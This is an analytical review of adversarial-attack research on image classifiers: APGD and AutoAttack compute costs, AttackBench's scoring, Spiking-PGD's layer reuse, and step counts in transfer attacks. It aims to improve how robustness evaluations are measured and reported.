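In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically so that a poor manual choice can't make the attack fail. APGD starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57 and so on, at shrinking intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed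 since then. After halving, it resumes from the best image so far. Each step also continues part of the previous move, which evens out sudden changes of direction. APGD therefore crosses the region quickly and takes smaller steps only when the loss stops improving steadily.

### What a full AutoAttack run costs

Croce and Hein combined APGD with two existing attacks into AutoAttack, which has become the standard test of robustness. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10%.

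A copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists the four parts of the standard version. The first is APGD with cross-entropy loss. The second is APGD with a loss based on ratios of score differences, aimed at each of nine wrong labels in turn. The third is FAB, the minimum-norm attack with two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, also aimed at nine labels. The last is Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps a change if it helps. A copy of the code on Hugging Face sets FAB to 100 iterations and Square Attack to 5,000 queries. With APGD's usual 100 iterations, an image that resists everything costs:

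| Part | Iterations | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| APGD, nine target labels | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, nine target labels | 900 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 6,900 | 7,800 | 1,900 |

AutoAttack's 9,700 passes are about 240 times as many as 20-step PGD needs, and more than half of them are for random search. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a different count of at least 4,900 iterations.

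Unless the network is robust, few images go through every attack in AutoAttack, because each attack runs only on images that have survived so far. In one evaluation log on Hugging Face, the network classified 9,327 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. AutoAttack ran only on those, which filled 37 batches of 256 instead of 40. In the first five batches, the first attack fooled 264 of 1,280 images, and those needed no further work. An image that the first attack fools takes about 200 passes. If a network still classifies 6,000 test images correctly at the end, those images alone have taken 58 million passes.

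The AutoAttack ensemble does not always fool a network on many more images than a single attack does. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested an undefended CIFAR-10 network under an $\ell_1$ limit. AutoAttack fooled it on 98.5% of 1,000 images, compared with 96.2% for one 100-step run of APGD and 95.7% for one of FMN.

### What shortens an attack

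Normalising the gradient discards its length and keeps only its direction, or only the signs of its entries. Without normalisation, an attack on a network whose gradient is a thousand times smaller takes steps a thousand times smaller, and may need far more of them. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the best attacks in their benchmark normalise or project the gradient. The effect on step size could explain this correlation, but the attacks also differ in other ways.

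None of the attacks that took first place in the benchmark used a fixed step size. Yu and colleagues use a common schedule in which the size at step $i$ of $I$ is $\epsilon(1+\cos(\pi i/I))$. With a limit $\epsilon$ of 8 levels and 100 steps, the size starts at 16 levels, falls to 8 at step 50 and is about 0.004 at step 99. The large early steps cross the allowed region, and the small late ones settle on a maximum. An attack planned for 100 steps but stopped at step 20 is therefore still changing pixel values by more than 14 levels at a time, whereas one planned for 20 steps has by then reduced its step size to almost nothing.

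The choice of loss can matter more than the number of steps. Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with several losses on the same networks. On a network defended with neural level sets, robust accuracy was 79.1% under the cross-entropy loss and 40.1% under the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares raw scores. AutoAttack gave a similar result of 39.8%.

Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of cross-entropy to rounding error. While the network still classifies the image correctly, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. If there are two labels and the correct one's score is 20 higher, $1-p$ is about $2\times10^{-9}$. The rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic is at most about $1.2\times10^{-7}$, by their estimate. If the gradient of the score difference has size 1, the error can therefore be about 58 times as large as the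 useful part.

Their remedy is to multiply all the scores by $t/\Delta$ before computing the loss, where $\Delta$ is the top score's lead over the second and is treated as a constant. With $t=1$, the lead in the example becomes 1, the useful part rises to about 0.013, and the possible error falls to about 9 millionths of the useful part. An earlier version of the loss used $t=1$ throughout, while the 2025 version recomputes the best $t$ at every step.

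This last refinement gains little. For two labels, the best $t$ satisfies $t = 1+e^{-t}$, so $t$ is about 1.28, and the useful part is only 3.5% larger than at $t=1$. On one large CIFAR-10 network, 100 steps reduced robust accuracy to 67.96% with cross-entropy, 65.96% with the earlier scaled loss and 65.95% with the new one, while AutoAttack reduced it to 65.87%. On another CIFAR-10 network, the new loss reduced robust accuracy only to 47.1%, compared with 39.8% for AutoAttack.

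Rounding may not explain the whole improvement. With more than two labels, rescaling the scores also changes how much weight the gradient gives each wrong label, so the attack would move in a different direction even in exact arithmetic. The GAMA-PGD attack, which uses a different loss, did better than the new loss on four of the five CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks that Yu and colleagues tested.

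The number of steps depends partly on where the attack starts. In the two-pixel example, an attack with steps of 2 levels needs 0, 8, 12 or 14 steps, depending on the starting corner. A random start doesn't help on average under the linear approximation, because the random changes cancel out, but it can move the image away from a point where the loss is flat. Some attackers train a network to supply a good starting point.

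Restarts help when a loss has several peaks. The two-pixel example has only one, so a restart there would just repeat the work. Shirian and colleagues found that running APGD five times instead of once raised its success rate from 95.6% to 98.1% on 4,750 images. Giving FMN five times as many steps, 500 instead of 100, raised its success rate from 96.0% to 96.4%. These are different attacks, so the comparison doesn't prove that restarts are generally the better use of compute. Restarts can also waste compute. The benchmark of Cinà and colleagues stops every attack after 2,000 passes, and one library's APGD, which made five random starts by default instead of one, used up its passes before it could try smaller perturbation limits.

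The shape of the allowed region matters too. Shirian and colleagues gave APGD 100 steps on 800 ImageNet images under an $\ell_1$ limit, and it fooled a vision transformer on 63.5% of them. When they also barred any single value from changing by more than 32/255, the success rate rose to 78.75%. Every perturbation within both limits was already allowed under the first, so the original run must have missed successful perturbations for at least 122 images. The second limit made the search easier, even though it allowed fewer perturbations.

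Early stopping cuts running time by a smaller fraction than it cuts the average step count, because graphics processors run attacks on images in batches. If 255 of the 256 images in a batch have finished, the program still has to continue for the last one, and it saves time on the others only if it removes them from the batch.

### Keeping the steps and reusing the layers

Cutting the number of steps saves compute, but the attack then recomputes the gradient fewer times. Spiking-PGD, an attack by Hou and colleagues (ICLR 2026), is designed to save compute within each step instead. It takes the full number of steps but recomputes a layer only if its input has changed enough.

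For a linear layer $A$, let $a_t$ be the input at step $t$ and $\hat{o}_t$ the output that the attack uses. With a threshold $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the rule is

$$\hat{o}_t = \begin{cases} A(a_t) & \text{if } \|a_t - a_{t-1}\| / \|a_t\| \ge \rho \\ \hat{o}_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, a layer might multiply its input by 3 and have a threshold of 1%. If the input goes from 2.00 to 2.01, it changes by 0.5%, which is below the threshold, so the attack keeps the old output of 6.00 instead of computing 6.03.

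The stored 6.00 doesn't depend on the new input, so the backward pass computes a gradient of zero for this layer, and no gradient reaches the pixels. Hou and colleagues replace the zero with a surrogate gradient. They record the gradient of the loss with respect to the stored output and multiply it by the transposed weights, as an ordinary backward pass would. In the example, this restores the layer's slope from 0 to 3. In their tests, attacks without the surrogate were much weaker, especially when they reused many layers.

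The paper also proves that early stopping is a special case of its approach. An attack can be described by a table with a row for each step and a column for each layer, where 1 means the attack computes the layer and 0 means it reuses the old result. A table with ones in the first $S$ rows and zeros below uses the same compute and produces the same image as stopping after $S$ steps. The best table within a given compute limit must therefore be at least as good as the best stopping point. With 20 steps and 18 layers there are $2^{360}$ tables, or about $10^{108}$, and only 20 of them represent stopping after one or more steps.

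The proof does not fully apply to Spiking-PGD. It assumes the image does not change in a step that computes no layers, but in Spiking-PGD the surrogate gradient keeps pushing the image in its last direction. The proof also concerns the best possible table, and a single threshold can produce only a few of all the tables.

A single threshold for all layers can also make the whole forward pass a repeat, because if the first layer reuses its output, every later layer receives the same input as before. The first layer changes least. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, its relative change was 1.2% at the first comparison and about 0.7% later, far less than the last layer's. A 2% threshold on every layer of that network would therefore make every forward pass after the first step repeat the first one. Small changes could add up without triggering a new computation, because the rule compares each input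 only with the one just before it. The attack would then follow its first gradient to the edge of the allowed region, as FGSM does, but in small steps.

Hou and colleagues compared Spiking-PGD with PGD, the basic iterative method and a variant with momentum on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, using a ResNet-18 network. They counted the compute for 20 full steps as 100%, so a baseline with 5 steps used 25%. For Spiking-PGD, they varied the threshold and measured the share of full-precision operations that the attack carried out. Spiking-PGD reduced the network's accuracy more than the baselines did at every compute level, and the gap was widest when compute was low. The momentum variant was the strongest baseline, but it also weakened sharply with fewer steps. On two networks that classify scientific papers from their citations, with 200 steps as the reference, Spiking-PGD did better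 than the baselines at most compute levels.

Spiking-PGD's advantage when compute is low may come partly from the step size. Hou and colleagues kept the baselines' original settings and changed only the number of steps. If PGD moves each pixel value by 2 levels per step under a limit of 8, two steps from the original image cover only 4 levels. Spiking-PGD still takes 20 steps, so it can reach the limit even if it reuses almost all of its earlier results. A baseline with larger steps would have been a harder test. The advantage also grew as the perturbation limit fell from 8/255 to 2/255, as one would expect if a nearly linear loss makes old results safer to reuse.

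### From operations to seconds

Whether Spiking-PGD and a baseline attack use equal compute depends on the backward pass. Spiking-PGD skips work in the forward pass, but in the backward pass the surrogate gradient is still multiplied by the weights of every reused layer. At a stated 30% of full compute, a baseline takes 6 steps, which require 6 forward and 6 backward passes, or 12 in total. If Spiking-PGD does the equivalent of 6 forward passes and all 20 backward passes, its total is 26.

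The count appears to leave out this backward work. In one adversarial training run, Hou and colleagues report a share of 14.2857%, or one seventh. A seven-step attack would have that share if it computed the first step in full and reused every layer afterwards. Including the backward multiplications would give 8 passes out of 14, or 57%. On that basis, even eliminating every forward pass would make the attack at most twice as fast as the full version.

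Hou and colleagues give no running times, and several things could cancel the remaining saving. The program must measure the change in each layer's input before deciding whether to skip that layer, and the processor may sit idle while it waits. In a batch, some images may need a new computation when others don't. The program must also keep each layer's last input and output from one step to the next, whereas plain PGD can discard them. Graphics processors are most efficient at large matrix multiplications, so removing some of them may not shorten the run in proportion.

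Even the number of whole passes is a poor predictor of running time. When Cinà and colleagues tested attacks on CIFAR-10 under the maximum norm, APGD used 23% fewer passes than plain PGD but took two and a half times as long.

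## Comparing attacks under the same compute budget

An attack that converges in 10 steps can need almost twice as many passes through the model as one that takes 30. For example, the first attack might compute a gradient for each of ten labels at every step, which takes 10 forward and 100 backward passes overall. The second might use one forward and one backward pass per step, for a total of 60.

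Two attacks that use the same number of passes can require different amounts of compute. A pass through a large network takes more operations than one through a small network, and Hou and colleagues showed that an attack can skip some of the layers within a pass. Papers may also use different perturbation limits. A model may still classify an image correctly after 30 attack steps at a limit of 4/255 but misclassify it after two steps at 16/255.

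The choice of limit also affects comparisons between defences. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that moving away from the usual limit changed nearly every defence's position in rankings based on AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under the $\ell_2$ norm.

### How AttackBench counts and scores

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to distrust published comparisons of attacks: researchers test on different networks with different measures of success, use library versions of attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and allow some attacks far more compute than others. AttackBench (AAAI 2025) is an attempt to hold all of this constant.

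The benchmark wraps the target network in software that counts the forward and backward passes an attack uses on each image. The cap is 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 steps of plain PGD. Cinà and colleagues call each pass a "query", a word that research on gradient-free attacks uses for a request to the target model.

Once an image has used up its passes, the wrapper returns the correct label on every forward pass and a zero gradient on every backward pass. The attack can keep running without an error, but it can't make any more progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation so far, so an attack isn't penalised if its last image is worse than an earlier one. None of this requires changes to the attack's code.

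A minimum-norm attack can be used in this set-up as it is, but a fixed-limit attack needs a search because each run only tests whether the attack succeeds at a given limit. In the maximum norm, the search starts with a limit of one brightness level. It doubles the limit after a failure and halves it after a success until it has found one limit at which the attack fails and one at which it succeeds. It then repeatedly halves the interval between them.

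If an attack fails at 1, 2 and 4 levels and succeeds at 8, it has used four of its ten runs. Each of the other six halves the interval between 4 and 8, reducing its width from 4 levels to 4/64, or about 0.06. The ten runs split the cap of 2,000 passes evenly, so each gets 200, enough for 100 PGD steps.

The results give a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. It starts at the network's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that it classifies correctly, and falls as the perturbation limit rises. A better attack makes the curve fall sooner and leaves a smaller area under it. This area equals the average size of the smallest perturbation that the attack found for each image, with images that the network already misclassified counting as zero, because each correctly classified image adds to the curve until the limit reaches that size.

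For comparison, the benchmark constructs an ideal attack from all the tested ones. If three attacks fool the network on an image with perturbations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the ideal attack gets 0.3. Local optimality measures how close an attack comes to this ideal on one network:

$$\text{local optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the clean accuracy, $\epsilon_0$ is the smallest limit at which the ideal attack reduces accuracy to zero, and the two $A$ terms are the areas under the curves from 0 to $\epsilon_0$. The product $\rho\,\epsilon_0$ is the area under the curve for an attack that never succeeds. The published formula uses the accuracy at $\epsilon_0$ instead of $\rho$, which would make the product zero, but the accompanying text and the 2026 paper by Scionis and colleagues make clear that it should be the clean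 accuracy.

With a clean accuracy of 0.9, a range of 1.0, an area of 0.40 for the attack and 0.30 for the ideal, the score is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1.0 - 0.40}{0.9 \times 1.0 - 0.30} = \frac{0.50}{0.60} \approx 0.83$$

In this example, the attack that scores 0.83 produces perturbations that are on average a third larger than the best known ones. The score does not mean that the attack fooled the network on 83% of the images. An attack's global optimality is the mean of its local scores over all the networks in the test.

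### Which attacks came out ahead

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the inventors' own code. They ran them against five CIFAR-10 networks, using all 10,000 test images, and four ImageNet networks, using 5,000 images. They report 815 experiments, but their breakdown of 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet adds up to 650. They ran fewer experiments on ImageNet because they dropped some implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10.

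These are the two highest global optimality scores for each norm in the published version:

| Norm | CIFAR-10, first | CIFAR-10, second | ImageNet, first | ImageNet, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero, 99.8% | FMN, 87.5% |
| $\ell_1$ | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD, 98.0% | PDPGD, 97.3% |
| $\ell_2$ | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% | Targeted APGD, 98.1% |
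| $\ell_\infty$ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% | PDPGD and FMN, 98.2% |

PDPGD and σ-zero are minimum-norm attacks, and targeted APGD aims at several wrong labels in turn. Only σ-zero has a clear lead; in the other comparisons, the top two attacks are within 2.3 points of each other. A difference of a tenth of a point is too small to justify preferring one attack over another.

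Some of the benchmark's authors also invented σ-zero, DDN and FMN, and two of them wrote AdvLib, one of the six libraries. This overlap doesn't invalidate the results, since the code is public, but it makes replication by others more useful.

The same attack could score very differently in different implementations. On CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_1$ norm, APGD scored 90.9% with its inventors' code and about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Cinà and colleagues inspected both programs and attribute the gap to ART's default of five random starts, which used up the allowed passes too early.

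However, they did not rerun ART's version with a single start, and restarts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, ART's APGD scored 95.8% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, close to the original code's 97.9%. If that run also used five starts, the restarts did little harm. The $\ell_1$ attacks may also have differed, because the inventors' code used a variant of APGD adapted to that norm, while the benchmark lists ART's version as plain APGD.

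On ImageNet, the original implementation of APGD scored 36.2% under the $\ell_2$ norm and 39.1% under the maximum norm, compared with 95.9% and 97.0% for AdvLib's version. Cinà and colleagues point to the default loss, which is cross-entropy in the original and a ratio of score differences in AdvLib. This explanation is plausible, since Yu and colleagues changed only the loss and lowered one network's measured robust accuracy by 39 points.

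But this explanation also comes from reading the code, not from a run that changed only the loss. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the two versions scored within about a point of each other under the maximum norm. The published table also shows similar results for both on ImageNet under the $\ell_2$ norm, which contradicts the 36.2% in the text.

### Equal passes, unequal seconds

Two attacks on ImageNet under the maximum norm each used 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, but AdvLib's APGD took 334 seconds and the basic iterative method in Foolbox, another library, took 1,294. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, the APGD implementation by the attack's inventors used about 30% fewer passes than PDPGD but took about three times as long, 1,086 seconds compared with 339.

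Most of this difference probably comes from the benchmark's search over limits. Each image soon has its own limit, and only AdvLib lets a fixed-limit attack use a different limit for each image in a batch. With the other libraries, the program presumably has to split the batch into smaller groups, which wastes much of a graphics processor's capacity. Three results in the extended version of the paper by Cinà and colleagues support this explanation:

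- On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, under the maximum norm, PGD took 261 seconds in AdvLib and 727 in Foolbox with the same passes.
- FMN, which doesn't need the search, took between 263 and 271 seconds on that network whether it came from AdvLib, Foolbox or its inventors.
- When the program attacked one image at a time, the five leading attacks under the maximum norm all took between 8.8 and 12.4 seconds.

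An attacker who uses the same limit for every image would not need the search and would probably see smaller gaps. The benchmark's times are a fair measure of how long a given library takes to find minimal perturbations, but a poor guide to the underlying attack's speed.

APGD used 23% fewer passes than PGD on CIFAR-10, apparently because its code skips images that the network already misclassifies. The five networks misclassified about 24% of the images before any attack. On the images it did attack, APGD used about as many passes as PGD.

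Dividing the published times by the published passes would also give the wrong time per pass. On CIFAR-10, the pass counts are averages over the five networks, while the times match those of the slowest network. The times are also probably per batch, because running 10,000 images for 2,000 passes each would take 20 million passes, far too many for one of the V100 processors in the test to finish in five minutes.

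The benchmark ran on a shared cluster, where other users' jobs can slow a test down, but some of the variation in time is too regular to come from that. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, Foolbox's basic iterative method took 402 seconds on the undefended network and 708 on an adversarially trained one. Under the maximum norm, it took 692 seconds on the undefended network and 451 on the adversarially trained one. The inventors' implementation of APGD showed the same reversal, while AdvLib's PGD took between 260 and 282 seconds in all four cases. Random delays are unlikely to affect two separate attacks in the same way, so the mix of limits within each batch is a likelier cause.

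The wrapper can also distort run times, because an attack keeps running after it reaches the cap and the recorded time may include that extra running. ART's version of the Carlini–Wagner attack took 2,270 seconds for 1,997 counted passes on the undefended network, nearly nine times as long as AdvLib's PGD took for 1,990. Cinà and colleagues don't report how much of the 2,270 seconds came after the cap.

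### How far to trust the ranking

On the project's website, Cinà, Rony and Pintor describe the best attack as the one that finds the smallest perturbations "with fewer queries and less time". But the optimality score depends only on perturbation size, so finishing early doesn't raise an attack's score. On ImageNet under the $\ell_1$ norm, the elastic-net attack came fifth with a score of 90.7%, using 609 passes and 78 seconds. APGD came first with 98.0%, but it took more than twice the passes and 14 times the time. Many users would prefer the elastic-net attack, but they wouldn't choose it from the ranking alone.

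With a single cap, each attack is also tested at only one level of compute. FGSM, with a search over limits, used about 60 passes and scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10 under the maximum norm. AdvLib's PGD used about 1,990 passes and scored 93.2%. The table doesn't show what PGD would have scored with 60 passes, or whether the ranking at 200 passes would be similar to the one at 2,000.

The cap also disadvantages slow attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack had to fit its whole search over penalty weights into 2,000 passes, so its score is a poor measure of its strength without the cap.

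Apart from that change, Cinà and colleagues kept every implementation's default settings. This is a reasonable test of what a user gets without tuning, but the scores depend on the defaults as well as the attack. For example, on one adversarially trained network under the $\ell_2$ norm, PGD scored 94.9% in the TorchAttacks library and 29.4% in AdvLib, with almost the same number of passes.

The ideal attack is built from the attacks being compared, so if all of them miss a small perturbation, perhaps because they follow the same misleading gradient, they can still score close to 100%. Adding a better attack lowers the older scores. In the worked example, if a new attack reduced the best area from 0.30 to 0.20 and the range stayed the same, the score would fall from 0.83 to 0.71.

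The range can depend on a single image, because its upper end, $\epsilon_0$, is the perturbation needed for the image that is hardest to attack. One unusually hard image among 10,000 could double the range from 1.0 to 2.0 while barely changing either area. The score would then rise to 1.40/1.50, or 0.93, even though the attack had not changed.

A single network can also determine an attack's rank. Under the maximum norm, AdvLib's version of FAB scored between 96.6% and 98.4% on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks, but 0.6% on the fifth, whose defence obscures the gradient. This lowered its average to 78.3%, well outside the top five attacks. Without that network, its average would have been 97.8%, and it would have ranked third, behind the two forms of APGD. For testing a network with usable gradients, the scores on similar networks are more informative than the global average.

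### Sharing passes among several attacks

AttackBench tests each attack alone and gives each the same compute budget. Scionis and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AttackBench, regard both as limitations. Attacks can complement each other, because one may find small perturbations on images where another fails. And some of the attacks the team selected needed only 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000 passes, since further steps rarely improved the result.

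They therefore set one total for a group of attacks and let a program divide it. The program starts with no passes assigned. At each round it considers giving one attack a larger share, and chooses the change with the greatest gain in average optimality per added pass:

$$\text{gain per pass} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{\text{added passes}}$$

If the group scores 0.90, adding attack A for 200 passes might raise the score to 0.93, and adding attack B for 1,000 passes might raise it to 0.96. B improves the score more, but A gains 0.015 per hundred passes and B only 0.006, so the program adds A first. This procedure doesn't guarantee the best way to divide the passes, because the most efficient choice in one round can rule out a better combination later.

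Scionis and colleagues tested their groups on 13 defended networks that they had not used to choose those groups. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, a group with 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, the group matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 networks with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. Under the maximum norm, their groups matched or beat it on at most 10.

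These results make a good case for choosing the compute budget before the attacks. The score still depends on which attacks are in the pool, since it measures distance from the pool's best results. AutoAttack is also at a disadvantage when the measure covers a range of perturbation sizes, because users normally run it at one size limit.

### Cost to reach a target, or success at every cost

Papers that claim an attack is efficient usually report how many steps it needs to reach some success rate. An alternative is to plot success rate against compute at a fixed perturbation limit. AttackBench instead fixes the compute cap and varies the perturbation size.

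Take two hypothetical attacks, tested on the same images at the same limit:

| Passes per image | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 45% |
| 60 | 84% | 80% |
| 200 | 85% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 85% | 97% |

A needs a third as many passes as B to reach 80% success, but only B reaches 90%, which it does within 200 passes. An author who picks the target after seeing the results can therefore make either attack look better. A test with a cap of 2,000 passes favours B and hides how quickly A gets most of its successes.

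Averaging steps over only the successful images is even more misleading. Suppose an attack fools the network on 60 of 100 images in 5 steps each and fails on the rest, so its average is 5 steps. A stronger attack fools the network on the same 60 images in 5 steps each and on another 35 in 50 steps each, for an average of about 22. The stronger attack seems more than four times slower because it also succeeded on harder images.

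The full curve avoids these problems but has others. If an attack sets its step sizes for a planned number of steps, each point on the curve needs its own run, so the curve takes a lot of compute to produce. The curve also doesn't show which images each attack succeeded on. Attack A might succeed on exactly the 3% that B misses, in which case running both would help more than giving B extra steps.

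The curve of attack strength against compute may look quite different at another perturbation limit, and it also depends on how compute is counted. Hou and colleagues plot attack strength at several levels of compute, and they report that adversarial training with their method gave comparable results with 30% of the original compute. Both results rely on a compute count that seems to leave out much of the backward pass. Correcting it would move the points on their plot to the right, toward higher compute.

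The compute needed to reach a target is useful to an attacker with a definite goal, provided that the authors chose the target in advance and state how many images never reached it. The curve of results against compute is better for a reader whose goal differs from the authors'.

### What a paper has to state

"Our attack converges in ten steps instead of fifty" can't be checked without further information. Another researcher would need the following:

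- The network and the images, including whether images that the network already misclassified count as successes. AttackBench records a digital fingerprint of each image, so that later tests can confirm that they used the same ones.
- The norm, the perturbation limit and the rule for declaring convergence. For a minimum-norm attack, the distribution of perturbation sizes takes the place of the limit.
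- The loss, step size, schedule, starting point, number of restarts and library version. The differences between implementations of APGD and PGD show that naming the attack is not enough.
- Forward and backward passes per image, counted separately and including restarts and any search over limits or penalty weights. If the attack skips part of a pass, the authors should count operations in both directions.
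- Elapsed time with the processor and batch size, and whether the figure is for one image or a batch. Times from different hardware are not comparable, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge.
- The success rate at several compute levels, with the share of images on which the attack never succeeded.
- The settings of the rival attack at each compute level. A rival designed for fifty steps needs a larger step size if it has only ten, or it may not be able to use the whole perturbation limit.

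*AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, provides the benchmark as a Python package that records perturbation sizes, passes and running time, so much of this no longer requires special software. It supports attacks including APGD, PDPGD and FMN, but not σ-zero, the clear leader under the $\ell_0$ norm. Anyone comparing a new attack with σ-zero therefore has to supply σ-zero's code.

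## Attacks on unseen models and on vision-language models

AttackBench gives every attack the gradients of the target model. An attacker who has to use a surrogate model can tell when the attack has converged on the surrogate, but not whether the last fifty steps made the image more or less likely to fool the target.

The two-pixel example from earlier can show how this happens. Let its loss be the surrogate's, and suppose that three possible targets respond to the same changes $u$ and $v$ with losses of

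$$A = 1+0.03u+0.03v \qquad B = 1+0.03u \qquad C = 1+0.03u-0.03v$$

| Step | $u$ | $v$ | Surrogate | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 8 | −4 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.36 |
| 8 | 8 | −8 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.48 |

Raising $u$ increases the loss on all three targets, but their losses respond differently to $v$, which the attack raises for two steps and then lowers for six. If each target misreads the image once its loss exceeds 1.2, A misreads it from step 2 to step 4 and is right again from step 5. B and C both misread it from step 4 onwards, but the loss on B stays constant while the loss on C keeps rising. The surrogate's loss rises at every step in all three cases. Saving the image with the highest surrogate loss is sensible when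 the surrogate is also the target, but here it would give the attacker an image that no longer fools A.

*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) reports a similar mismatch for attacks on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The results give the overlap between predicted and true regions, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. On one surrogate, plain PGD reduced the overlap to 0.81%, and CosPGD, a variant designed for this task, reduced it to 0.64%. But CosPGD did less damage than PGD on all nine other networks. On a deeper version of the surrogate, the overlap was 80.2% without an attack, 20.3% under CosPGD and 15.0% under PGD. A momentum variant was weaker than both on the surrogate, at 0.99%, but it reduced the overlap on the deeper network to 9.6%.

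### Targeted attacks that need hundreds of steps

Researchers used to give transfer attacks 20 steps or fewer. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, showed that this is far too few for a targeted attack, which has to produce one particular wrong label. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style images, each with an assigned target label, under a maximum-norm limit of 16 brightness levels. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the success rates were:

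| Target network | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| VGG16 | Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Inception-v3 | Logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

The logit loss is the negative of the target label's raw score, so lowering the loss raises the score. Twenty steps of 2 levels were enough to cross the whole allowed range, so the gains after step 20 can't come from letting pixels move farther.

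*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reran the logit attack with the same code and averaged five runs. On DenseNet-121, the success rates were 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8%, close to the original figures. The need for more steps has become common knowledge, and *Everywhere Attack* (2025) repeats it as background.

Running too few steps can also make the weaker loss look better. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues optimised each image on several surrogates at once and compared cross-entropy with a loss designed to keep the gradient large. Averaged over six targets, the second loss led by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps, but cross-entropy led by 87.7% to 84.4% after 100.

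Zhao and colleagues explain the advantage of the logit loss by the size of the gradient. If $z_t$ is the target label's score on the surrogate and $p_t$ its probability, then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{logit}}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

The first gradient vanishes as $p_t$ approaches 1, while the second stays constant. An attack with the logit loss can therefore keep raising the target label's score even when the surrogate gives that label nearly all the probability.

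This is probably only part of the explanation, because a signed step ignores the size of the gradient. Written out in full, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = -(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla z_t - \sum_{j \ne t} \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}\,\nabla z_j\Big)$$

The shrinking factor $1-p_t$ multiplies every entry of the gradient equally, so it doesn't change the signs until rounding errors dominate. Zhao and colleagues' momentum formula also cancels the factor, because it divides each gradient by its $\ell_1$ norm before adding it to the earlier ones. The factor would matter more in a program that summed the raw gradients, because the large early gradients would outweigh the small late ones.

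However, the sum inside the brackets changes the direction of the step. Under cross-entropy, the attack uses part of the perturbation to lower the scores of rival labels, mostly those that are strongest on the surrogate, but the strongest rivals on the target may be different. The logit loss has no such term. Zhao and colleagues found that the Carlini–Wagner loss, which also suppresses rivals, did consistently worse than the logit loss, and they suggest the same explanation.

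### Why plain PGD stalls after ten steps

Liu and colleagues found almost no benefit from extra steps. They ran plain PGD on a ResNet-50 surrogate and tested the images on ten other ImageNet networks. The average success rate was 13.4% after 10 steps, 14.1% after 20 and 13.7% after 40. On Inception-ResNet-v2, the rates were 13.64%, 13.92% and 13.22%. Between 20 and 40 steps, the rate fell on nine of the ten networks, by less than a percentage point each time.

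These results are compatible with the earlier ones, partly because Liu and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. Such an untargeted attack can use any of the many directions that move the image away from its true label, whereas a targeted attack has to find one that leads to the same label on both networks. Zhao and colleagues also observed that untargeted transfer converges quickly.

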